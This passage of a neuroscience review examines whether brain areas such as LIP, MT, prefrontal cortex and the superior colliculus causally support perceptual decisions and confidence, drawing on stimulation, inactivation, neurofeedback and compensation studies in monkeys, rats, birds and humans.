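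This undermines the original finding but does not show that the prefrontal cortex has no role. In the first experiment, the comparison closest to the original was between two groups of 12. With groups that small, a one-tailed test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about one standard deviation. The exclusion rule also covered trials after stimulation, so if stimulation pushed some people's ratings to an extreme, the rule would have removed the people whom stimulation affected most. Some of the original researchers criticised the replication in 2018, and Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response to Ruby et al* that the criticisms were misplaced.

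Later work has not settled the matter. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported* compared stimulation of the lateral prefrontal cortex with stimulation of a touch area in the same people, and concluded that the prefrontal area supports judgments about one's own perception of faces. An experiment that Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) cite in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* found that stimulating a nearby area, the front of the prefrontal cortex, had the opposite effect and made confidence more informative. When Martin, Lane and Hsu (2022) registered a plan for a new test in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, they still called the evidence from brain stimulation inconsistent.

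Evidence from brain damage is more favourable. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, a review, concludes that prefrontal damage makes people's confidence less accurate but leaves their performance relatively intact. In one study that Bor and colleagues describe, seven patients with damage near the front of the prefrontal cortex were worse at judging the accuracy of their perception, but not of their memory. In the monkey experiments, nearby areas mattered for judging memory, so humans and monkeys may differ in which areas support each kind of judgment.

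### Training people to produce a confidence pattern

Cortese and colleagues intervened on the output of a decoder trained to distinguish high from low confidence using patterns of brain activity. To train it, they scanned 17 people who judged the direction of moving dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Decoding worked mostly in frontal and parietal areas.

Ten of these people then did neurofeedback, in which they learned to change their own brain activity by seeing a measure of it. They were told only to make a disc on the screen as large as possible, and a larger disc earned them more money. They didn't know that the disc grew when their activity more closely matched the decoder's pattern for high confidence or, in other sessions, low confidence. Each person trained for two days towards one pattern and, about a week later, for two days towards the other. They rated their confidence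 in the dot task before and after each kind of training.

Confidence moved in the intended direction in 16 of 20 cases, while accuracy did not change. The evidence is better for raising confidence than for lowering it. Nine of the ten people became more confident after training towards the high pattern. Those who did this training first gained about 0.4 points on average. Seven became less confident after training towards the low pattern, which would happen by chance about 17% of the time. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.047) only after the researchers scaled up the second week's changes to allow for weaker training effects.

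Rewarding a pattern that the decoder had linked to confidence changed people's later ratings, which is better evidence than successful decoding alone. Motivation probably doesn't explain the change, because both kinds of training paid people for a larger disc. People also didn't seem to be following the experimenters' wishes, since five guessed correctly and four incorrectly when asked which training they had received first.

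Even so, neurofeedback is a less direct intervention than an electrode. People could have reached the rewarded pattern by changing activity elsewhere in the brain, which might have altered their confidence. The training also changed the level of confidence, so, as in the pulvinar experiment, people may have felt surer or just become more willing to press the button for a high rating. Cortese and colleagues report further analyses that make a simple shift in response criterion unlikely.

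### The disputed role of the superior colliculus

The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, is a contested case, and so far the argument rests on recordings. Odegaard, Grimaldi and colleagues (2018), in *Superior colliculus neuronal ensemble activity signals optimal rather than subjective confidence*, recorded from it while monkeys judged moving dots and could sometimes opt out by taking a sure bet. In the first task, a decoder predicted the monkeys' choices better on trials where they had declined the sure bet, much as earlier recordings from LIP would suggest.

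In the second task, the researchers used displays that the monkeys judged equally accurately but opted out of at different rates. The decoder now performed about equally well whether the monkeys were more or less confident. Odegaard and colleagues conclude that the colliculus tracks how likely a decision is to be correct (optimal confidence) but probably plays no critical part in the confidence the animal reports (subjective confidence).

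The weak point is that the decoder learned to predict choices, so it might miss a confidence signal in the colliculus. Zylberberg and Shadlen found a signal of this kind in LIP. A similar objection applies to Cortese and colleagues, who argue that confidence arises after the perceptual decision partly because their decoder for motion direction could predict accuracy but not confidence.

*Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior* (2021) proposes how decision circuits could produce both choice and confidence signals. In its model, neurons differ in how strongly evidence for the opposite choice inhibits them. Strongly inhibited neurons track the difference in evidence between the two choices, which is needed to choose between them. Weakly inhibited neurons mostly track the evidence for their own side and could supply confidence.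 Two displays could therefore produce equal accuracy but different confidence without a separate brain area for confidence. A preliminary analysis of recordings from the colliculus found the predicted variation in inhibition.

Silencing the colliculus might not show whether it affects confidence separately from choice. The National Eye Institute's *Activity in brain system that controls eye movements* (2024) describes research that found the colliculus also plays an important role in categorising what an animal sees. Silencing it could therefore impair the choice itself, and any change in confidence might result from that impairment.

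### A separate stage for confidence?

If disturbing the brain makes confidence less informative but leaves choices as accurate as before, it must have disrupted something outside the process that produces the choice. Neither weaker evidence nor a stricter criterion explains this combination. The experiments on rats and on monkeys' memory therefore support a separate stage for confidence better than the pulvinar experiment does. But that stage may only use confidence rather than compute it. Cortese and colleagues raise this problem for the magnetic stimulation in humans, which might have added noise to the readout of confidence without altering confidence itself.

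The memory experiments provide the strongest evidence, because problems with motivation, risk or placing bets should not depend on where a picture came in a list. It is harder to tell whether silencing the rats' orbitofrontal cortex affected their confidence or their control of waiting. The ultrasound experiment is similarly hard to interpret, because the monkeys developed an aversion to one of the options.

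To test whether an area supplies confidence or helps the animal act on it, experimenters could silence the area while the same animal reports its confidence in two ways, such as by waiting on some trials and betting on others. If the area supplies confidence, both reports should become less informative. If only the waiting times become less informative, the animal still knows how sure it is, and the area probably helps it use that knowledge to decide when to leave.

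## Why was it surprising that silencing area LIP left choices intact?

By 2016, area LIP was the leading candidate for where monkeys form decisions about moving dots. Its activity followed the accumulating evidence and predicted the monkey's choice much better than activity in MT did. Yet when researchers silenced the part of LIP where they had recorded these signals, the monkeys judged motion about as well as before. Silencing MT in the same monkeys removed most of their sensitivity to motion.

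### The case for LIP

Shadlen and Newsome (1996), in *Motion perception*, described an initial study of LIP neurons in monkeys judging the direction of moving dots. Over the next decade, researchers found that these neurons behave much as a running total of evidence should. Their firing rises as evidence builds up for the target in their response field and falls as evidence builds up against it, and it changes faster when the motion is stronger. The dots are in another part of the visual field, so the neurons are not simply responding to the motion.

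Some part of the brain has to keep such a total. Monkeys judge motion more accurately when they watch it for longer, so they must combine evidence over time, but MT neurons mostly respond to the current motion. In *A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making* (2003), Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues built a computer model in which LIP-like neurons add up the output of MT-like neurons. Kiani and Shadlen later linked the same LIP activity to confidence. But the superior colliculus and parts of the frontal cortex carry similar signals, so LIP might only reflect a decision formed elsewhere.

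### Stimulating LIP

Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, tested whether LIP influences the decision. They stimulated 24 sites in two monkeys, with one of the two targets in the response field of the neurons at each site. On a random half of the trials, they applied 10 to 20 microamps from the moment the dots appeared until the monkey moved its eyes. The monkeys could respond whenever they were ready.

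The current made the monkeys choose the target in the response field slightly more often. They also chose it sooner and took longer to choose the other target. The table gives each effect as the extra coherence that would have produced it.

| Effect of the current | Monkey B | Monkey S |
|---|---|---|
| More choices of the target in the response field | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Faster choices of that target | 4.3% | 1.7% |
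| Slower choices of the other target | 7.7% | 1.6% |

On interleaved trials with a single target and nothing to decide, the current changed response times by less than 2 milliseconds on average, so it did not just speed up or slow down eye movements in general.

These effects are small next to those of stimulating MT. Among sites where the current had similar effects on response time, it shifted choices by the equivalent of 11.1% coherence in MT but only 1.6% in LIP. Hanks and colleagues explain the difference with the bounded accumulation model, in which extra activity in MT adds a little evidence at every moment, so its effect builds up over the trial, while extra activity in LIP adds a fixed amount to the accumulated total. In the model fitted to monkey B, the current in LIP moved the total 16.9% of the way to the bound. If the dots have no net motion and the two bounds would otherwise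 be equally far away, the total then reaches the favoured bound first on 58% of trials instead of 50%.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Stimulating MT in the same monkey had about the same effect as 5 extra spikes per second, and LIP firing rises by about 27 spikes per second during a decision. Five extra spikes per second in LIP would therefore be 18.5% of that rise. The researchers call the calculation speculative because the current may not change firing equally in both areas.

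Hanks and colleagues concluded that LIP is part of the causal chain leading to the decision. But an electrode can also excite nerve fibres that reach LIP from other areas and send signals backwards to the neurons those fibres come from. The researchers could not rule out that this caused some of the effects.

### Silencing both areas

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues recorded from MT and LIP in two monkeys, then silenced each area with muscimol, which acts on cell bodies but spares passing fibres. The monkeys watched a patch of 19 small striped elements instead of dots. The motion came in seven pulses of 150 milliseconds each, and its strength varied from pulse to pulse. After a delay, the monkeys looked at one of two targets to report the overall direction. They could not opt out or place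 a bet, so the experiment measured their choices but not their confidence.

As in earlier studies, LIP firing ramped up or down according to the strength of the motion. To measure choice probability, Katz and colleagues replayed identical sequences of ambiguous motion. Mean choice probability was 0.54 for 90 MT neurons, just above chance (0.5), and 0.70 for 96 LIP neurons.

Part of the difference between the areas may come from when the researchers counted spikes. According to one figure caption, they counted spikes during the motion in both areas. But according to the methods section, they did this only for MT, and for LIP they used a 400-millisecond window ending 100 milliseconds before the eye movement. Because the monkeys had to wait after the motion ended, most of that window would fall in the waiting period, when they had probably decided and were preparing to move their eyes.

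Katz and colleagues silenced the places where they had found the most neurons with typical MT or LIP responses. They estimate that each injection into LIP silenced neurons within a radius of at least 2.5 millimetres, about 25 times as far as the current directly reached in the Hanks experiment. If LIP computes the decision, silencing this much of it should have had more than a small effect on the monkeys' choices.

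They described the choices in each session with the curve

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*x* − α)))

Here *P* is the probability of choosing the target on the side opposite the recorded LIP, and *x* is the strength of motion towards that target. β is the monkey's sensitivity to motion, and α is its bias. Accumulating evidence less well would lower β, while reluctance to choose the target on the affected side would shift α.

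Silencing MT reduced sensitivity by 68.5% across six sessions. In three sessions the researchers also moved the stimulus outside the affected part of the visual field, and the monkeys' performance recovered, so the drug had not simply made them less alert. Silencing LIP reduced sensitivity by 3.7% across 21 sessions, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and caused no detectable bias (p = 0.93).

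Suppose an unbiased monkey normally gets 75% of trials right at some motion strength. The drop in sensitivity after silencing MT would reduce this to 59%, and the drop after silencing LIP would reduce it to 74%. The reported statistics are compatible with a somewhat larger drop in sensitivity after silencing LIP, up to roughly 9%, but the monkey would still be right 73% of the time.

### Checks on the missing effect

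The result would mean little if the drug had failed to silence LIP. In every session, recordings at least a millimetre from the injection site showed that neurons had stopped firing, usually within 15 minutes. A few spikes occasionally persisted, but they showed no selectivity in the tests used to identify MT and LIP neurons and probably came from incoming fibres.

Silencing LIP also changed the monkeys' behaviour in another task. Two targets flashed for 200 milliseconds, one on each side, and after a delay of up to three seconds the monkey could look to where either one had been. Across 34 sessions, silencing reduced choices of the side opposite the silenced area by 8.9% on average, and eye movements to that side landed 0.36 degrees further from the target. In one session, the share of choices to that side fell from 56% to 31%. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific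 in free-choice decisions* notes that earlier silencing experiments had found a similar bias.

The free-choice result shows that the drug reached neurons that influence behaviour, but the two tasks differ in more than the need to weigh evidence. In the free-choice task, the monkey had to remember where the targets had been, and it lost nothing by favouring one side. In the motion task, the targets stayed on the screen and favouring one side earned the monkey fewer rewards, so it had a reason to resist any bias. The size of the free-choice bias in a session did not predict any change in the motion task.

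The monkeys could have changed strategy without becoming less accurate. If LIP stores the running total of the evidence, a monkey with LIP silenced might forget the early evidence and rely more on the last few pulses. Katz and colleagues used the random differences between pulses to estimate how much each one influenced the choice. Silencing LIP did not make the monkeys rely more on early or late pulses, whereas silencing MT reduced the influence of all seven pulses by roughly the same amount.

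Another possibility is that the LIP in the other hemisphere compensated, since the drug silenced only one side and the two targets were normally on opposite sides of the screen. In six further sessions, the researchers placed both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves. They again found no clear change, which makes compensation by the other hemisphere unlikely, although six sessions could miss a small effect.

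If other areas had gradually taken over from LIP, accuracy should have dipped and then recovered. A running average over 40 trials showed no dip, and neither did 13 sessions in which the monkeys worked during the drug infusion. The monkeys also didn't seem to cope better with the drug across sessions. One monkey's change in sensitivity after treatment did drift slightly over the study (p = 0.023), but a similar drift appeared in sessions with saline or no injection.

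Katz and colleagues acknowledge that muscimol acts too slowly to rule out very rapid compensation. Later studies, including *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found that silencing LIP did bias choices.

### Why LIP might predict choices that do not need it

Katz and colleagues offer several explanations for the activity they recorded. LIP may receive feedback from areas where the decision has already formed. Its activity may also be a by-product of extensive training, in which the monkeys practise linking motion to eye movements until LIP reflects the link. Or LIP may contribute to the decision alongside other areas that carry the same information and can support the decision without it. In each case, LIP neurons would predict the choice and silencing them might have little effect on it, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the explanations.

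The stimulation result could be evidence that LIP contributes to the decision, because a current in LIP should not affect the decision if LIP only receives a copy of it. Katz and colleagues reply that the current may have acted through connected areas. The tasks also differed. The monkeys in the Hanks experiment answered when they were ready, and stimulation affected the timing of their answers more than the answers themselves. The monkeys in the Katz experiment had to wait for a signal before answering, so the researchers could not have seen whether silencing LIP changed how soon the monkeys decided.

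### Parietal cortex in rats

A year earlier, Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) had found a similar mismatch in rats, in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*. Their 14 rats heard random clicks from a speaker on each side for up to a second, then had to poke their noses into the port on the side with more clicks. Neurons ramp up with the difference in clicks in both the posterior parietal cortex, which some researchers consider the rat counterpart of LIP, and the frontal orienting fields, which help plan turns to the left or right.

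Silencing the frontal area on one side produced a large bias, with the rats' accuracy 52 percentage points higher when the correct port was on the injected side than when it was on the other. After silencing parietal cortex, the difference was only 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Raising the dose to 2,500 nanograms, more than eight times the usual maximum, did not produce a reliable bias either. Silencing parietal cortex on both sides reduced accuracy by 3.6%, compared with 10.3% for the frontal area at half the dose.

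As in monkeys, silencing parietal cortex had a larger effect when the animal had nothing to judge. On interleaved trials where either port gave a reward, silencing one side shifted the rats' choices towards that side by 26 percentage points. Erlich and colleagues also silenced one side of parietal cortex together with both sides of the frontal area, and this time the parietal injection did bias decisions about the clicks, by 15.1%. Parietal cortex therefore seems to have a weak, redundant influence on these decisions that stronger signals from the frontal area normally override.

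Choices depend more on other parts of the circuit. *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation* reports that rats need the front upper part of the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, to perform the clicks task normally.

Results are less clear for visual evidence. In *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex*, mice compared the number of towers on their left and right. Silencing various cortical areas impaired their use of this evidence, and parietal cortex was among the areas tested. Erlich and colleagues had already noticed such conflicts between rodent studies. They suggested that rodents might need parietal cortex for visual evidence but not for sounds, or that silencing it might also disturb the visual areas next to it.

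### The missing test of confidence

Erlich and colleagues also suggest that the brain might use parietal cortex to compute confidence while other areas produce the choice. An experiment that measures only choices would miss this role. An animal could use this confidence to improve its behaviour over many trials. If it can answer whenever it likes, it could also use confidence to decide when to commit to a choice, which would fit the effect of LIP stimulation on response times.

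Testing this idea in monkeys would require silencing LIP while the animals report their confidence. Searches of PubMed and the web found no such experiment. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch had monkeys bet on their choices, but they recorded from LIP without silencing it. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* combined silencing with a sure bet, but in MT. So it is unknown whether the monkeys in the Katz experiment felt less sure of their choices, or became worse at telling good decisions from bad ones.

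The sure-bet task would need changes for this purpose. Silencing LIP makes monkeys avoid targets on one side when they are free to choose, and the sure bet is a target. A monkey might take it more or less often because of where it was on the screen. Experimenters would have to vary its position, or let the monkey report confidence without moving its eyes.

### Judging the direction of self-motion

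A third mismatch involves the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), a neighbour of LIP that responds both to visual motion and to signals from the balance organs of the inner ear. Chen, Deangelis and Angelaki (2013), in *Functional specializations of the ventral intraparietal area for multisensory heading discrimination*, recorded from VIP while monkeys judged small differences in their direction of movement. Choice probabilities were much higher in VIP than in MSTd, the upper part of MST.

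Mean noise correlation, which measures how much two neurons' firing rises and falls together when the stimulus is fixed, was also higher in VIP (0.14) than in MSTd (0.04). This may explain the higher choice probabilities in VIP, since a neuron that doesn't influence the choice can still predict it if its firing is correlated with that of neurons that do.

Yet monkeys get worse at judging their heading when experimenters silence MSTd, but not when they silence VIP. In *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) tried to work out from these results how much weight the brain gives each area. They found that the brain could be giving VIP either too little or too much weight for the information it carries, depending on the structure of the noise that neurons share.

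The second answer sounds wrong at first, because silencing an area with a lot of weight ought to do harm. But suppose each area provides an independent estimate of heading, with a variance of 1 in MSTd and 3 in VIP. If the brain gives VIP a weight of *a* and MSTd the rest, the variance of the combined estimate is

(1 − *a*)² × 1 + *a*² × 3

The variance is lowest, at 0.75, when VIP gets a quarter of the weight. A brain that weights the two areas equally gets a variance of 1, the same as it would get from MSTd alone. If that brain can switch entirely to whichever area still works, silencing VIP will not affect its performance, even though VIP had supplied half of the estimate. Silencing MSTd will triple the variance.

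## Does a missing effect show that a signal is unused?

Silencing a brain area can leave behaviour unchanged even if the animal normally uses that area's signals. Other neurons may take over while the targeted ones are silent, or they may have carried the same information all along. Experimenters can also miss a real effect by silencing too little tissue or averaging over too many trials. Later experiments suggest that some of these problems hid an effect of silencing LIP.

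### A bias that fades

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced LIP in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. Two of the monkeys judged whether dots moved left or right. The other two saw a target appear on each side of the screen, up to 240 milliseconds apart, and after a delay looked at where the first one had been.

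The researchers first mapped the LIP neurons that keep firing while a monkey remembers where to look, because such neurons also track accumulating evidence. These neurons spanned 6 to 10 millimetres of cortex from front to back and 3 to 7 millimetres from top to bottom. In three monkeys, the researchers injected muscimol at four depths in this region. In the fourth, they used an engineered receptor activated by a low dose of the drug clozapine.

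All four monkeys then chose the side opposite the silenced LIP less often, and this bias was significant in each monkey over the first 100 trials. The effects on sensitivity differed between monkeys, and the researchers find them hard to interpret. They note that the LIP in the other hemisphere was intact and still carried evidence for and against both options.

The bias then faded. In sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys at first got about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on the affected side, compared with 80 to 100% when it was on the other side. This gap had almost closed by 500 trials. The change within sessions was highly significant in three monkeys and borderline in the fourth (p = 0.06).

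The initial bias also weakened from one session to the next in all three monkeys that received muscimol, even though they rested for at least three days after each drug session. One monkey's first injection was more than twice the usual volume, so the dose may explain part of its decline. The fourth monkey received clozapine at doses that varied between sessions, which could have hidden a similar decline.

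Electrodes showed that the silenced neurons stayed quiet throughout each session, so they had not recovered. At the end of a session, the researchers held out two equal pieces of fruit, one on each side of the monkey's mouth. The two monkeys that took this test still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side. They had therefore overcome the bias in the trained task, where it reduced the juice they earned, but not in the fruit test, where either choice brought the same reward. Katz and colleagues had similarly found a bias in free choices but none in judgments of motion.

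It is unclear which neurons took over. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest parts of LIP that the drug did not reach, LIP in the other hemisphere, or frontal areas with similar activity. The review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes two brain-imaging experiments that fit the last two possibilities. In one, monkeys with LIP silenced on one side sometimes still chose a target on the affected side, and on those trials several areas in both hemispheres were more active than usual. In the other, activity rose most in the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements. Neither result shows that the extra activity caused the recovery.

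### Explaining the earlier null result

Jeurissen and colleagues estimate that they silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues did. They suspect that the earlier experiment left many of the relevant neurons working, so the effect was weaker and the surviving neurons could compensate faster.

A 1.5-fold difference in volume increases the radius of a sphere only slightly, from 2.5 millimetres, the figure that Katz and colleagues gave, to about 2.9 millimetres. Better evidence comes from a session in which Jeurissen and colleagues injected 8 microlitres of muscimol instead of their usual 20 and saw no effect on behaviour. Katz and colleagues had injected 7.4 microlitres on average, at a similar concentration. But this was a single session, the fourth in a monkey whose bias was already weakening.

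Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the moving elements in the earlier experiment were so conspicuous that the monkeys had little need to accumulate evidence over time. The earlier data offer little support for this, because the monkeys used all seven pulses of motion to make their choices, and silencing LIP did not impair performance in two extra sessions with standard dots either.

Katz and colleagues had looked for compensation, but their checks could have missed a bias like the one Jeurissen and colleagues found. They averaged all 21 sessions together to look for changes within a session, and used a single estimate from each whole session to look for changes between sessions. Both analyses would dilute a bias limited to the early trials of the early sessions.

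Suppose a monkey gets 60% of trials right when the correct target is on the affected side and 90% when it is on the other, so that it chooses the affected side on 35% of trials instead of 50%. If six of the 21 sessions began this way and the rest showed no bias, the average would start at about 46%. Each point in the running average combined 40 trials from every session, or 840 choices, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of two or three percentage points from the baseline sessions, and a drop of four points would be easy to miss.

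This explains how an early bias could have gone unnoticed, but it is not evidence that one existed. Katz and colleagues found no trend in bias across sessions in either monkey (p = 0.98 and 0.4).

### The location of the stimulus and the amount of tissue

Katz and colleagues put one of the response targets in the part of the visual field that the silenced LIP serves, and suggested that a future experiment could put the motion there instead. Zhou and Freedman compared the two placements in *Posterior parietal cortex plays a causal role in perceptual and categorical decisions* (2019). Silencing LIP impaired decisions more when the visual stimulus was in that part of the field than when the response targets were.

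UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* describes monkeys reporting the direction of moving dots by looking at a coloured spot, for example green for up and to the left and red for the opposite direction. Their decisions returned to normal when the drug wore off, and the recorded activity of the same neurons then correlated strongly with the kinds of decisions the drug had impaired. Freedman concludes that LIP does more to interpret what the monkey sees than to plan its response.

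The location of the stimulus can't fully explain the earlier null result, because Jeurissen and colleagues kept the dots on the unaffected side, as is usual in studies of LIP, and still found a bias. The biases were larger when the monkeys judged which target appeared first, a task in which one of the stimuli was on the affected side.

A cooling experiment supports the idea that the amount of silenced tissue matters. In *The Contribution of Parietal Cortex to Visual Salience*, Chen, Zirnsak and colleagues (2019) placed cooling loops in the groove that contains LIP and silenced a large part of parietal cortex in two monkeys. The monkeys could look at either of two targets that appeared at slightly different times. For the monkeys to choose both targets equally often, the one on the affected side had to appear earlier than without cooling, by 189 milliseconds in one monkey and 85 in the other.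 (The final version of the paper appeared in 2020 as *Parietal Cortex Regulates Visual Salience and Salience-Driven Behavior*.)

The researchers note that this effect is larger than in earlier experiments that silenced less tissue. But cooling only the lower part of the region worked as well as cooling all of it, so the effect does not simply grow with the volume silenced. The monkeys also earned a reward for choosing either target, so the experiment measured their preference, not how well they could judge evidence.

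### Suppressing MT with light

Compensation can also hide the role of an area that monkeys clearly use. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018), Fetsch, Odean and colleagues used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons with similar preferred directions while two monkeys did the dot task with a sure-bet option. The light came on with the dots in a random half of trials, and the researchers estimate that it affected neurons within 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres.

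If stimulating these neurons adds evidence for their preferred direction, suppressing them should remove some. The monkeys should choose that direction less often, and the bell-shaped curve for choosing the sure bet should shift the opposite way from how it shifts under stimulation. Both changes occurred on trials where the light reduced local firing by more than 45%. The choice curve shifted by the equivalent of 2.1% coherence and the sure-bet curve by 2.9%.

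These effects faded within a session. The table compares early and late trials in the ten sessions that were long enough, using only trials in which firing fell by at least 25%.

| | First 500 trials | Later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in choices away from the preferred direction | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Shift in the sure-bet curve | 3.8% | −0.1% |
| Average reduction in firing | 28% | 40% |

The late shifts did not differ significantly from zero, although the light was suppressing the neurons more strongly by then. In an earlier experiment on one of these monkeys, the effects of electrical stimulation stayed stable throughout the session. The researchers cannot tell whether the difference comes from suppressing neurons instead of exciting them, or from using light instead of current.

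The effect of the light also depended on how long the dots moved. In the first 500 trials, suppression shifted choices by 4.7% and the sure-bet curve by 5.7% when the display was short, but shifted both by less than 1% when the display lasted longer than about 350 milliseconds.

Simple accumulation does not easily explain this. If the light removes the same amount of evidence at every moment, the curves should shift by the same coherence however long the dots move. The light also suppressed early activity equally on short and long trials, and the animal could not know in advance how long a display would last. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues speculate that downstream circuits detect that the suppressed activity is abnormal and switch to other neurons. This explanation requires the switch to also undo the bias that had already built up.

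The monkeys earned about 4% more rewards on trials with the light on, because the bias was small and their sensitivity rose slightly. So if they learned to ignore the suppressed neurons, it was probably not because they were losing juice.

The researchers noticed the fading while collecting the data and chose their cutoff for suppression arbitrarily, so some caution is appropriate. The dependence on display length was also only marginally significant for choices (p = 0.04), though it was clearer for opting out (p = 0.002). Confidence seemed to recover sooner than choice, but that difference was not significant.

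Most sessions showed no reliable effect when all their trials were analysed together. An experimenter who used only long displays, or tested the monkeys only late in a session, might have concluded that neither choice nor confidence depends on MT. But when Katz and colleagues silenced a much larger part of MT with muscimol, accuracy dropped and stayed low. The monkeys may have compensated for the loss of a small cluster of neurons because neighbouring neurons still carried similar evidence.

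### When two areas carry the same signal

An animal may not need to compensate if its remaining neurons already carry enough information. Suppose two groups of neurons each carry evidence about the dots, and the animal adds their signals and chooses by the sign of the total. Each signal averages 1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left, with a standard deviation of 1. With one group alone, the animal gets 84% of trials right.

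If the noise in the two groups is independent, some of it cancels when the animal adds the signals, and accuracy rises to 92%. Silencing one group then lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points. If the noise is identical, none of it cancels and accuracy stays at 84%, so silencing one group has no effect on accuracy even though the animal was using both.

More generally, if *ρ* is the correlation between the noise in the two groups, accuracy with both is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below

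√(2 / (1 + *ρ*))

| Noise correlation | Accuracy with both groups | Accuracy with one | Cost of silencing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 84.1% | 8.0 points |
| 0.5 | 87.6% | 84.1% | 3.5 points |
| 0.8 | 85.4% | 84.1% | 1.3 points |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 |

Looking at early trials would not reveal this kind of redundancy, because silencing leaves accuracy unchanged even on the first trial. But stimulating one group could still show that the animal uses it, because the extra activity would bias the animal's choices.

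Silencing could also change confidence without changing choices. If the noise is identical in both groups, silencing one group halves the total but leaves its sign the same. As in the pulvinar example, every choice then stays the same but the animal opts out more often, unless it lowers its threshold to match.

Silencing both groups is the most direct test of redundancy. *Methods matter* gives an example from the control of eye movements, where the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each have a direct route to the neurons that move the eyes. An animal's eye movements recover if it permanently loses one of these areas, but stay impaired if it loses both. In the rat experiment by Erlich and colleagues, silencing parietal cortex likewise had a clearer effect when the frontal area was also silenced.

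### When silencing disturbs other areas

Silencing can also produce the opposite error, by changing behaviour that doesn't need information from the silenced area. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports examples in rats and songbirds.

The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, each with its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had shown that rats can still do this after permanent damage to motor cortex. Yet when the researchers injected a tiny amount of muscimol there in five rats, the rats' performance collapsed. The researchers later destroyed motor cortex in one of these rats, which performed normally ten days afterwards. Stimulating motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, so the sudden change in activity seems to have mattered more than the loss of information.

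The researchers could trace the cause in zebra finches, whose song circuit is better understood. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to set the timing of the song. Five birds with Nif permanently destroyed sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. In five other birds, silencing Nif with muscimol made the song resemble the unstructured sounds of young birds just learning to sing. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug probably didn't disrupt the song by leaking into HVC.

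Otchy and colleagues then destroyed Nif on one side in birds with electrodes already in HVC. In the four birds where the damage was nearly complete, HVC activity dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing had recovered by the third. The birds had little chance to practise before they recovered, and each regained its own original song, so they had probably not relearned it. HVC seems to need time to adjust to losing its usual excitation from Nif, but the birds can sing their songs without that input.

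Experiments on confidence could have the same problem, as the pulvinar model by Jaramillo and colleagues illustrates. The effects can reach nearby neurons as well as distant areas. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that suppressing part of a monkey's primary visual cortex with light also destabilised the responses of neighbouring neurons the light did not target.

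The bias that Jeurissen and colleagues found might also have come from a disturbance elsewhere that then corrected itself, but the pattern looks more like the monkeys learned to perform a particular task without LIP. They kept neglecting fruit on one side, which should have stopped if the affected circuits had returned to normal. Their improvement on the task also carried over from one session to the next. A temporary adjustment to LIP's silence should not have carried over, because LIP recovered between sessions.

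Recording from the areas that receive the silenced area's output can help to separate a loss of information from a general loss of excitation. Chen and colleagues recorded from the frontal eye field while cooling parietal cortex. Cooling reduced the frontal eye field's visual responses in general, but it had a larger effect on signals about which item stood out from its surroundings. A decoder's performance above chance fell by 39% when locating a uniquely coloured item among others, but by only 8% when locating an item shown alone. A general loss of excitation would not obviously affect one kind of information so much more than the other.

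Recovered behaviour does not prove that the circuit has returned to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals, but some HVC activity remained abnormal.

### Making a null result informative

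We can learn little from a non-significant result until we know how large an effect it rules out. Katz and colleagues measured a 3.7% drop in sensitivity after silencing LIP, with a *t* statistic of 1.4 in absolute value. Dividing the estimate by *t* gives a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. With 21 sessions, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 standard errors either side of the estimate, from a drop of about 9% to a rise of about 2%. If the standard error had been 20 points, the same estimate would also have been non-significant, but compatible with a drop of 45%.

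The interval excludes a drop close to the 68.5% seen after silencing MT, at least for whole sessions. The estimate of bias is much less precise, which matters because Jeurissen and colleagues found mainly a bias. Katz and colleagues report an average shift of −0.4% in the midpoint of the choice curve, and the same calculation gives an interval of about 10 points on either side.

Analysing early trials separately can catch an effect before the animal compensates, but it leaves much less data. Suppose silencing reduces choices of one side from 50% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, experimenters would need about 1,600 trials with silencing and as many without. If they used only the first 100 trials of each session, they would need 16 drug sessions. But the effect may weaken over those sessions, so testing more animals would be better than testing the same ones repeatedly.

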